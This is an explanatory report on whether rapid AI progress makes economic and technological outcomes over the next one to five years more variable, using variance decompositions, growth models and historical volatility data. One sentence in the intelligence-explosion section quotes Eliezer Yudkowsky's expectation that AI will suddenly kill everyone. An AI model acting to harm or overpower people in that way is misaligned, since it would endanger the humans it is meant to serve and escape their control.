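# Does rapid AI progress make the near future harder to predict? Evidence on the spread of outcomes and how forecasters express it

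## What it means for outcomes to become more variable

A forecast of next year's economic growth, a share price or the date of a scientific discovery is usually given as a single number. The outcome can be above or below that number, and the typical distance between them, or spread, differs between subjects and periods. Rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) in the 2020s raises the question of whether this spread is wider over the next one to five years than it used to be.

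How variable outcomes are matters to anyone who has to commit money or people in advance. A finance ministry can plan its spending around a central forecast of tax revenue, but the size of its reserve depends on how wrong that forecast could be. According to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026), large Wall Street firms expect US gross domestic product (GDP, the total value of the goods and services a country produces) to grow by 1.9% to 2.5% in 2027. The firms nearly agree, but a company that prepared only for growth in that range would not be ready for either of two very different AI scenarios that Bank of America's economists described. In one, continued double-digit growth in investment could push up wages and inflation. In the other, a collapse in AI spending would probably hit share prices, consumption and jobs.

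By late 2026 AI was improving faster than it had a year or two earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from August to October. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) recounted that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A week later, in *AI #197* (2026), Mowshowitz warned that AI will gain abilities that people were not considering in advance. The doubled pace does not establish that AI will surprise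 people in this way.

### The vocabulary of spread

US GDP growth in 2027 can serve as the example for all the definitions. Call it Y. Its expected value, μ, is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. *Outcome variance* is how widely Y would scatter around μ, measured as the average squared deviation:

Var(Y) = E((Y − μ)²)

Here E is the probability-weighted average. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, so it is again in percentage points.

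A single small deviation isn't enough to tell whether a year was easy to forecast or the forecasters were lucky. The Survey of Professional Forecasters is a quarterly poll by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. In the *Fourth Quarter 2025 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2025), the panel expected growth of 1.8% in 2026. By the *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), it expected 2.1%. If 2.1% proves right, the deviation from the earlier forecast is 0.3 percentage points, and its square is 0.09.

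A *density forecast* gives a probability distribution instead of a single number. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters See Lower Growth in 2026* (2026), panelists divide 100% among 11 ranges of growth. For 2027, they put an average of 41.9% on growth of 1.5% to 2.4%, 23.8% on 2.5% to 3.9%, 22.7% on 0.0% to 1.4%, 9.1% on a shrinking economy and 2.5% on growth of 4.0% or more. Placing each range's probability at its midpoint gives an expected value of about 1.8%, a variance of about 1.7 and a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points.

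A *quantile* is the value below which a given share of the probability lies. In the same answers, the 10% quantile is close to zero growth and the 90% quantile is close to 3.5%. Together they bound an 80% *prediction interval*, a range that should contain the outcome with 80% probability. Calibration tests measure how often outcomes actually fall inside such intervals. The *tails* are the extreme outcomes at either end, here a shrinking economy and growth of 4% or more.

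*Volatility* is the size of a quantity's unpredictable movements from one period to the next, usually given as a standard deviation. An economy that grew by exactly 1% every quarter would have zero volatility, even though it would be growing about twice as fast as the United States.

### Four claims that sound alike

People who call the future less predictable may mean that outcomes change faster, that outcomes are more spread out, that each forecaster is less sure, or that forecasters disagree more. Any of these can be true without the others.

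Outcomes become more variable when their variance increases. This variance is a property of the world, and forecasters may or may not notice a change in it. Faster change, by contrast, is a shift in the expected value. If expected growth rose from 2% to 4% and the standard deviation stayed at 1.3 percentage points, the economy would grow faster but be no harder to forecast. The US economy in 2025 is a small piece of evidence that AI can advance quickly without making GDP more variable. AI advanced quickly that year, and in December Gascon (2025), in *Revisiting Professional Forecasters' Past Performance and the Outlook for 2026*, judged the year's forecasts rather accurate so far.

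The remaining two claims concern the forecasters. *Forecast uncertainty* is the spread of one forecaster's own probability distribution. Binder, McElroy and Sheng, in *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, measure it as the variance of an individual's density forecast, at horizons from one to five years. *Disagreement* is the spread between different forecasters' central estimates. With n forecasters, whose point forecasts are f₁ to fₙ and average f̄, the usual formula is

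D = (1/n) · Σ (fᵢ − f̄)²

Two forecasters who both expect 2.2% and admit they could be wrong by 3 points are highly uncertain but don't disagree. If one were certain of 0% and the other of 4%, they would disagree widely with no uncertainty.

Surveys often collect only point forecasts, so researchers have used disagreement among forecasters as a stand-in for uncertainty, but it is a poor one. Rich and Tracy (2017), in *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction*, compared the two for individual members of the European Central Bank's panel, which had about 50 respondents a quarter from 1999 to 2014. All their measures of disagreement spiked in the financial crisis. Stated uncertainty spiked less, then stayed above its pre-crisis level. Much of the variation in uncertainty came from lasting differences between people, because some habitually gave wider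 distributions than others, whereas disagreement rose and fell for the whole panel together. After accounting for those patterns, Rich and Tracy found that disagreement explained very little of the uncertainty.

Lahiri and Sheng (2010) explain this in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* by showing that aggregate forecast uncertainty equals disagreement plus the variability that forecasters expect from future shocks common to all of them. When the environment is stable, the common part changes little and disagreement is a fair guide to uncertainty. When forecasters face a large shared unknown, they can agree closely and still all be unsure. This may be true of the Wall Street forecasts for 2027, which span 0.6 points, while the 80% interval from the Philadelphia Fed's panel spans about 3.5. Disagreement can still help to predict the distribution of US economic outcomes if the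 statistical model is simple enough, as Krüger and Nolte (2015) found in *Disagreement versus Uncertainty*.

### A steep trend can be easy to forecast

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score has since risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At that rate, a line starting from the 136.6 points of OpenAI's o1-mini reaches 153.2 in mid-November 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released that month, scored 154.0. Epoch fitted the trend after the fact, so the match doesn't prove that anyone could have predicted the score, but the line missed by less than one point on a climb of 17, which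 is little scatter around the trend.

A little algebra makes the point general. Suppose a score rises by b points a year, and each year adds an independent random shock with variance σ². After h years, the variance around the forecast is

h² · Var(b) + h · σ²

where Var(b) measures how unsure the forecaster is about the slope. The expected slope itself does not appear. A rise of 14 points a year, known for certain, leaves exactly as much variance as a rise of one point. Doubt about the slope is another matter, because its effect grows with the square of the horizon: over five years it counts 25 times, and the yearly shocks only five.

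AI trends have given forecasters reason for such doubt. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024. The further doubling at Anthropic also surprised well-informed people such as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Under METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, a developer that used to gain 10 points a year would now gain between 13 and 30. The gap between the low and high estimates would grow from 17 points after one year to 51 after three.

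### Chance, lack of knowledge and the law of total variance

Some of the spread in a forecast comes from chance, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. A forecaster with a perfect model of the economy would still miss the effects of next year's storms and strikes. The rest is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right, for instance whether AI will raise productivity soon or late. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg and colleagues, 2017) separates the two by whether more data can reduce the uncertainty, which is true only of the epistemic kind. *Understanding the Sources of Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (Rossi, Sekhposyan and Soupre, 2020) makes a similar distinction in economic forecasts, between the odds of outcomes under a known distribution and doubt about the distribution itself.

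A range of estimates can be wide even when the quantity being estimated does not vary. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, could complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval was this wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, which left METR without a firm upper bound. The model's ability was fixed, and adding harder tasks to the test would have narrowed the interval.

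Forecasters who are unsure which of several cases will come about can describe each one separately and then combine them. The result is a *mixture distribution*, which weights the distributions of the possible cases by their probabilities. Its variance follows the law of total variance. If C stands for the case that comes about, then

Var(Y) = E(Var(Y | C)) + Var(E(Y | C))

The first term is the average variance within the cases, and the second is the variance of the cases' means. The law holds because an outcome's distance from the overall mean is the sum of its distance from its case's mean and that mean's distance from the overall mean. Squaring this sum produces a cross term that averages to zero. If the spread within every case is pure chance, the first term is the aleatoric part of the variance and the second is the epistemic part. Forecasters are usually somewhat ignorant within each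 case too, so the terms match these parts only roughly.

Suppose a forecaster sees two possible cases for growth in 2027. The ordinary case has a probability of 90%, with mean growth of 2% and a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. The fast-AI case has a probability of 10%, with mean growth of 6% and a standard deviation of 3 points. The growth figures are invented for the arithmetic, but the 10% is of the same order as the 14% that economists gave to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

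- Overall mean: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4
- Variance within the cases: 0.9 × 1.69 + 0.1 × 9 = 2.42
- Variance between the means: 0.9 × (2 − 2.4)² + 0.1 × (6 − 2.4)² = 1.44
- Total variance: 3.86, for a standard deviation of about 2.0

Adding a case with a one-in-ten chance raises the expected value by only 0.4 points but more than doubles the variance, from 1.69 to 3.86. The next table assumes that outcomes within each case follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Its last column shows what a reader would infer from the mixture's mean and standard deviation alone.

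| | Ordinary case only | Mixture with 10% fast AI | One bell curve, same mean and variance as the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% prediction interval | 0.3% to 3.7% | 0.4% to 4.4% | −0.1% to 4.9% |
| Chance of a shrinking economy | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Chance of growth above 6% | 0.1% | 5% | 3% |

Most of the extra variance is in the upper tail. Although the variance doubles, the 80% interval hardly widens and the risk of a shrinking economy does not rise. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) raises the general objection that splitting the variance into parts is exact but leaves out the rest of the distribution's shape.

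With two cases, the term for the spread between the means equals p(1 − p)d², where p is the probability of the fast case and d is the distance between the means. As p rises, this term grows until the two cases are equally likely, then shrinks. A forecaster who became certain of the fast case would expect much higher growth, but this part of the variance would be zero.

### What would count as evidence

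Researchers can't observe outcome variance directly, because each year happens only once. They infer it from signs such as large forecast errors, but most of these signs have other possible causes, including bias. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that benchmark trends greatly overstate the length of real-world research tasks that AI can complete. If so, forecasts that rely on those trends will miss by a wide margin in the same direction each time, even if progress is steady.

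Variance can also rise without these signs appearing. *The role of macroeconomic and policy uncertainty in density forecast dispersion* compared the US panel's density forecasts from 1992 to 2016 with separate measures of economic uncertainty, and found little evidence that the forecasters' stated uncertainty reflected those measures. Narrow density forecasts in 2026 would therefore be only weak evidence that the variance of future outcomes is low.

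| Kind of evidence | What a rise in variance would look like | A rival explanation for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Economic theory | Models with realistic inputs give a wider range of growth rates once they include AI | The modeller chose wide inputs |
| Recorded data | Growth, prices or discoveries land further from their expected values than in earlier decades | A war, a pandemic or an energy shock; a fast trend that looks like scatter |
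| Market prices | Implied volatility (the volatility at which an option's price fits a pricing model) goes up | Investors pay more for protection without expecting larger moves |
| Expert surveys | The same people give wider density forecasts than before | New panelists with wider habits; disagreement that averaging has blended in |
| Scored forecasts | Errors grow, and fewer outcomes fall inside the stated intervals | Forecasters were always overconfident; the questions got harder |
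| Trend extrapolations and simulations | Results scatter more around the trend, or simulated paths fan out further | Noisy measurement; a benchmark that drifts away from real work |
| Scenarios | Authors give substantial probability to futures that lie far apart | Authors pick extremes because they are vivid |
| Experiments on readers | People who see current forecasts expect a wider range of outcomes | The wording or the chart changed and the forecast did not |

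## Theoretical reasons for a wider or narrower spread

Published forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ very widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares some of them. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates imply about 0.12 percentage points of extra growth a year over a decade, while the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the 2020s. A forecaster who can't rule out either view has reason to be unsure about the growth rate itself.

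### Doubt about the growth rate

Growth multiplies output each year, so economists work with the logarithm of output, which turns the multiplication into addition. Let g be the unknown average growth rate and σ² the variance of each year's independent shock. The variance of log output then builds up in the same way as that of a benchmark score with an uncertain slope:

Var(log output after h years) = h² · Var(g) + h · σ²

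Suppose σ is 2 percentage points. The table compares a forecaster who is fairly sure of the growth rate with one who is not.

| Standard deviation of g | Horizon | Variance from doubt about g | Variance from yearly shocks | Standard deviation of log output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1 year | 0.25 | 4 | 2.1 points |
| 0.5 points | 3 years | 2.25 | 12 | 3.8 points |
| 2 points | 1 year | 4 | 4 | 2.8 points |
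| 2 points | 3 years | 36 | 12 | 6.9 points |

When the standard deviation of the average growth rate, g, is 0.5 points, ordinary shocks account for 94% of the variance after one year and 84% after three. When it is 2 points, uncertainty about g accounts for half the variance after one year and three quarters after three. The two sources contribute equally after σ²/Var(g) years, which is 16 years in the first case and one year in the second. So AI makes little difference to the spread over one to five years unless it has made the average growth rate seriously uncertain.

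The historical record supports the smaller figure. Jones (2026) notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, but also thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed it up. A forecaster can arrive at the larger figure without expecting a boom. Someone who gives a 0.7% chance to Aschenbrenner's 30% growth, and is otherwise certain of 2.5%, has a standard deviation of about 2 points for g. All of that spread comes from one unlikely case, and no one can determine from data whether its probability is 0.7% or 0.07%.

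### More events in each year

AI could also make the yearly shocks larger. If one year brings as many discoveries, product launches and cyberattacks as k years used to, and each is as surprising as before, the yearly variance rises from σ² to kσ². With k = 2, a 2-point shock grows to 2.8 points, and a one-year forecast becomes as hard as a two-year forecast was.

This applies only to events big enough to matter individually. If small, independent discoveries arrive at random, a field that averages 10 a year will typically miss that average by about 3, or a third, while a field that averages 1,000 will miss by about 32, or 3%. A faster flow of minor advances can therefore make a field's total output easier to predict in percentage terms.

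### AI that speeds up AI research

Uncertainty about growth rates matters most where growth is fastest, which at present is in AI itself. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate the growth of "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. They estimate that each year hardware improves about 1.5 times, spending on it grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. Together these multiply effective compute by roughly 11 a year, which they round down to 10. But they also cite an estimate of 6 for the algorithms. If that is right, a forecast that uses 3 will be too low by a factor of 2 after one year, 8 after three and 32 after five.

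Feedback would make the spread grow faster still. Let A be the level of AI, and suppose that it improves at the rate

dA/dt = c · A^φ

where c sets the initial speed and φ measures how strongly further progress depends on the AI that already exists. If φ is 1, AI grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If φ is below 1, the percentage falls over time. If φ is above 1, better AI speeds up the percentage growth itself, and the curve is hyperbolic. The next table starts all three cases at A = 1 with c = 0.5 a year. The numbers are only illustrative.

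| φ | A after 1 year | A after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 16 |

After a year the highest path is only 14% above the lowest, a gap that noisy measurement could easily hide. After three years it is five times as high as the lowest, and after four years the equation makes it infinite. No real quantity can get there, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend any such curve into an S shape, but they say nobody knows when the frictions will set in for AI research. Until someone does, a forecaster has to spread probability over all three rows, and a median forecast gives a decision-maker little information.

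### Many firms, one technology

Large economies are steadier than the firms in them because good and bad luck average out. If n firms each have variance s², and every pair has correlation r (0 for firms whose fortunes are unrelated, 1 for firms that move in lockstep), the variance of their average is

s² · (1/n + (1 − 1/n) · r)

If 100 firms each have a standard deviation of 20 points and are uncorrelated, their average has a standard deviation of only 2 points. A correlation of 0.1 between firms raises this to 6.6 points, and a correlation of 0.3 raises it to 11. At either correlation, adding more firms barely reduces it.

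AI could raise r in several ways. Companies that run on the same few models share those models' outages and security flaws, and companies that supply the same few data-centre builders all lose orders if those builders stop spending. GlobalCapital's *The economy is now a huge VC bet* (2026) observes that investors who make many long-shot bets usually win often enough, but can't diversify when a single technology drives the whole economy. Small changes in the odds of a transformative outcome can then justify large moves in share prices.

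*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) models how a technology's risk comes to be shared. At the start, an old technology produces nearly everything, and a few small firms use a new one. Adopting the new technology everywhere would change average productivity by an unobservable amount ψ, which could be positive or negative. Beliefs about ψ start with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

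Investors watch the small firms and revise their beliefs. A full switch is irreversible and costly, so it happens only if the gain they expect passes a threshold. The threshold is higher when the switch costs more, when ψ is more uncertain or when people dislike risk more. Only about 2% of the simulated technologies pass it. Early on, the new firms could all fail without noticeably reducing anyone's total wealth, so the risk is firm-specific. As adoption becomes more likely, everyone's future income comes to depend on the same unknown ψ, so the risk becomes economy-wide even though investors know more about ψ than they did at the start.

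The model's predictions for volatility follow from this shift:

- Shares of the new firms are always more volatile than the rest.
- Their volatility first dips and then climbs steeply. Good news about ψ raises expected profits, but it also raises the return that investors demand for bearing a shared risk. Midway through the revolution the two effects offset each other, and later the demanded return dominates.
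- Volatility in the old economy rises slowly from the beginning.
- Both kinds of volatility peak around the time when adoption becomes certain.

Pástor and Veronesi find this pattern in the internet years, with a peak in 2002. Faster adoption is a concern in their model because it leaves less time to learn about ψ, so the economy commits to the technology while uncertainty is still high.

The model became famous for implying that rational investors could produce a boom and a crash in technology shares. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran its code and found that the crash depends on a simplification. In the simplified model, society decides once, on a fixed date, whether to adopt the technology. Just before that date, a little good news can change the expected outcome from "never adopt" to "adopt now", so shared risk jumps and prices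 fall. When adopters can choose the date, good news brings expected adoption forward gradually, shared risk rises smoothly and prices climb throughout. Gutierrez and Ready also note that, in the model, profits must keep improving while prices fall; in the dot-com crash, profits fell too.

If their criticism is right, there is no crash, but risk still shifts from individual firms to the whole economy. This suggests that the spread of outcomes in the 2020s will widen gradually rather than spike. How far the shift has progressed depends on the probability of full adoption, which Gutierrez and Ready call difficult, if not impossible, to calculate precisely, but they cite a survey in which about 70% of firms were actively incorporating AI.

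### Accidents, misuse and the policy response

Tasks in an economy depend on one another, and a failure in one of these "weak links", as Jones calls them, can spoil the rest. In the working-paper version of the same essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones points out that weak links delay the gains from AI and may bring forward the harm. Large gains have to wait until machines can do nearly every task in the chain, but an attacker needs to break only one. Jones's examples are a hack of the financial system and the misuse of a virology lab.

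Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists known for their scepticism about sudden economic change from AI, agree on the timing. They note in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow organisational adoption. If so, AI could lengthen the lower tail of outcomes years before the upper one.

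Variance is a poor measure of this danger. Suppose growth averages 2% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and AI adds a 2% yearly chance of an incident that cuts output by 5%. The standard deviation rises only from 2 to 2.1 points, but the chance that the economy shrinks by more than 3% rises from 0.6% to 1.6%.

Policy can narrow the spread by limiting the worst outcomes. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have contributed to a brief plunge in US share prices, regulators added circuit breakers, which curb trading when prices move too far. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar protection elsewhere, such as paying people to find software flaws in hospitals and power grids and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Variance depends on the square of a loss, so halving the damage from an incident cuts its contribution to the variance to about a quarter.

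Governments can also add uncertainty. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US record on such protection underwhelming and warn that neglect may force governments into drastic restrictions later. Even good policy may deliberately slow growth. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes work by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which gradual adoption can be best for society when a technology's harms are uncertain.

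### Slow adoption, bottlenecks and better forecasts

Slow adoption narrows the near-term spread by spreading the uncertainty about AI's effect over more years. Suppose a forecaster's standard deviation for AI's eventual effect on output is 20 points. If the effect arrives evenly over 40 years, this uncertainty adds 0.5 points to the standard deviation of yearly growth, compared with 2 points if it arrives evenly over 10 years. Those are the two values in the growth table above, so the pace of adoption alone can determine whether ordinary shocks or uncertainty about AI adds more to the spread of a three-year forecast.

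Estimates of that pace vary widely. Electric dynamos took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the writer Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that under 10 years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them, and a 25% chance that it will be under three.

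Bottlenecks work through a rule that computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. If AI does a share a of the work s times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

When AI can do half the work, even great uncertainty about its abilities leaves little uncertainty about how much faster the whole job gets. Speeding up that half tenfold makes the whole job 1.8 times as fast, and speeding it up a thousandfold makes the job 2.0 times as fast. When AI can do 95% of the work, the same two speed-ups make the job 6.9 and 19.6 times as fast. Bottlenecks therefore narrow the spread only while the share of work that AI can't do is large, and forecasters disagree about how long that will last.

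Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build an economic model around such limits. They find that, for individual tasks in key US industries, capital's productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. Automation raises growth by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. According to Princeton's (2026) summary of the paper, automation accounts for about half of past growth, but it can also create bottlenecks and spread capital thin.

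In their simulations, growth accelerates slowly at first. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes results in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from Jones's essay. But the framework allows a wide range of outcomes. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest of the main scenarios. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, based on the view that automation will come earlier. Coey attributes the disagreement between economists and AI optimists largely to the question of how much bottlenecks limit growth.

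Better forecasting, with or without AI, would narrow only part of the spread, because it can reduce doubt about g but can't remove the shocks. In the three-year case with a 2-point standard deviation for g, a forecaster who learned the true value of g would see the standard deviation of log output fall from 6.9 to 3.5 points. With a 0.5-point standard deviation for g, it would fall only from 3.8 to 3.5. How much AI could improve on human forecasters is disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a guide in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology (2025), suspect that trained teams already come close to the limit set by chance on geopolitical questions. Alexander sees no reason why human performance should be near that limit.

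### Cowen: the end of an unusually stable era

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues that people alive today have seen an unrepresentative sample of history. Most Americans have spent their whole lives in a dominant and physically safe United States, without truly radical technological change. In his view, AI is now bringing such change, and geopolitical tension may end American dominance and safety. He expects this return to "moving" history to cause great upheavals in people's fortunes, but he also expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably.

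When printing began, nobody foresaw its effects, from the scientific revolution to the wars of religion. Cowen sees no reason to expect better foresight about AI, and recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. As a probability distribution, this would be wide and flat. Cowen's view also undermines the formula for growth, because a forecaster who estimates σ from the decades since the Second World War would be measuring shocks in a period that he considers abnormally quiet.

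It is less clear how much of this applies to the next few years. Cowen accepts that people can predict the short term, if imperfectly, and doubts only predictions about the medium and long term, but he doesn't say where the short term ends. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, objects that people can make sound predictions about immediate effects even if long-run effects are unknowable. For example, engineers can tell that a certain reactor design might melt down without knowing the future of nuclear power.

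The 150 years of roughly 2% growth also count against Cowen's view, since they include electrification, the car and both world wars. These upheavals did not change the long-run average, although growth in single years could still have varied widely. We would need to know how often radical change happens outside a calm era and how far it shifts outcomes, but printing, fossil fuels and a few similar cases are too small a sample to estimate either.

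### Narayanan and Kapoor: a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to transform society, but over decades. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish four steps: inventing a method, building products with it, individuals deciding to use them, and use spreading through society. Each step has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned whole plants around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. AlphaZero, an AI system for board games, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of similar learning from experience, because their mistakes happen on real roads.

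Counting users can also overstate how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. On this view, even a sudden jump in what models can do would affect the economy gradually. And once machines take over a task, its price drops and people move to work that machines can't yet do.

Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument for predictable GDP growth but do not extend it to the rest of society. In their guide, they call AI's social effects three to five years ahead "anyone's guess", even if models stopped improving. AI companions and cases of "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while widely predicted election manipulation did not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor expect individual habits to change slowly but predictably, and institutional reform to be much more uncertain. US air traffic control, for example, still runs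 on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

The whole case depends on how fast AI diffuses, which the two sides measure differently. Narayanan and Kapoor look at how intensively people use AI. In 2025, almost a year after ChatGPT added models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. Alexander looks at revenue, which has grown faster at AI companies than it did at personal-computer companies at the same stage.

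Even with a settled measure of diffusion, the probability of extreme outcomes would remain uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor present their account as the median outcome and give no probabilities for it. They also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. Their view amounts to a mixture of two widely separated cases, and its variance depends on how likely each case is, which they do not estimate.

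### The case for an intelligence explosion

People who expect an intelligence explosion think that AI can make most of its progress without waiting for hospitals, factories and other ordinary organisations to reorganise. They expect better AI to do better AI research, with each round of improvement shortening the next. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* draws a contrast with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress in which superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a research lab.

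On this view, slow adoption would not delay the effects for long either. Companies were slow to adopt computers partly because they had to hire specialists to run them. Alexander argues that a sufficiently capable AI could do the specialists' work itself, connect itself to a customer's systems and plan the staff's training. Alexander's median estimate is that AI will take four years to go from doing 90% of knowledge work to outclassing the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. That is shorter than the median for adoption, so in most of the futures Alexander considers, superhuman AI arrives before human-level AI has finished spreading.

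Falling computing costs would let the same budget buy more of the work AI can already do. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed task drops fourfold a year, work that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years. This would hold even if the best models stopped improving.

The outcome depends on φ, the strength of the feedback. Alexander argues that AI could supply far more research talent than there are computers to run experiments on, and that nobody knows whether progress would then fizzle out or "go vertical". *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* credits Tom Davidson with identifying the demanding conditions under which automated AI research leads to explosive economic growth. Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that there is little direct evidence on AI's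 research ability. In their own test of two projects, agents completed the engineering but made little progress on the research questions. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and colleagues add that some bottlenecks go unnoticed until they limit progress. For example, few people saw the importance of energy supply before companies had begun to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

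Forecasters can take an explosion seriously and still be unsure of its date. Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, so the middle half of the distribution covers 18 years. An extreme outcome also might not show up in growth figures beforehand. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone.

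## Recorded data from earlier technological change and from 2023 to 2026

In theory AI could widen the spread of outcomes, narrow it or leave it unchanged for years. To see which has happened so far, we need to compare recent US growth with earlier periods, which differed greatly from one another. *The decline in volatility in the US economy* (Gadea, Gómez-Loscos and Pérez-Quirós, 2018) divides quarterly GDP growth from 1875 to 2014 into three periods. The table gives the paper's figures, with the standard deviations multiplied by four to match official US statistics, which state quarterly growth as an annual rate. The last row covers the 15 quarters from January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, to September 2026.

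| Period | Standard deviation of quarterly growth | Average length of an expansion | Average fall in output in a recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1875 to mid-1946 | 11.7 points | 9 quarters | 5.3% |
| Mid-1946 to mid-1984 | 4.7 points | 13 quarters | 1.9% |
| Mid-1984 to mid-2014 | 2.4 points | 27 quarters | 1.7% |
| January 2023 to September 2026 | 1.5 points | No recession | No recession |

This comparison overstates how calm the recent years were, because any short period without a recession looks calm. Gadea and colleagues also estimated a model that separates expansions from recessions. In that model, the remaining variation within each phase from 1984 to 2014 has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. Growth since 2023 has therefore varied about as much as is normal in a modern expansion, or slightly less.

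### The Great Moderation and the crises after it

Economists call the mid-1980s drop in the volatility of US output the Great Moderation. The FRED Blog (2017) notes that employment and inflation also became steadier. According to the St. Louis Fed's *International Economic Trends* (2005), volatility fell earlier and more gradually in Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom than in the United States, stayed roughly constant in France, and rose again in Japan after the early 1980s.

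Whether the calm should last depends on its cause. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson, whose work the St. Louis Fed summarises, found that better monetary policy played only a small role. They attributed most of the decline in volatility to smaller international shocks, such as the oil supply disruptions that hit many countries at once in the 1970s. If they are right, volatility will return when such shocks do, with or without AI. Federal Reserve History's *The Great Moderation* questions whether the period was just lucky, since it included the stock market crash of 1987, the Asian financial crisis and the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. On that view, the economy had become better at absorbing shocks.

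The standard deviation fell after 1984 because expansions became longer and smoother, while recessions stayed nearly as deep as before. Gadea and colleagues replaced each recession after 1984 with a randomly chosen one from 1946 to 1984, repeated this 10,000 times, and still found the drop in volatility every time. When they replaced the expansions instead, the drop disappeared. A run of calm quarters is therefore poor evidence that the risk of a severe downturn has fallen.

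An economic crisis can be a very bad draw from an unchanged distribution of outcomes. The Great Moderation continued after the financial crisis of 2008, which had seemed to end it. In *Great Moderation and Great Recession* (2018), Gadea and colleagues found that output volatility stayed low despite the large loss of output. Jason Furman, then chair of President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, reached a similar conclusion about quarterly GDP and monthly job growth in a speech that Conversable Economist (2014) discusses.

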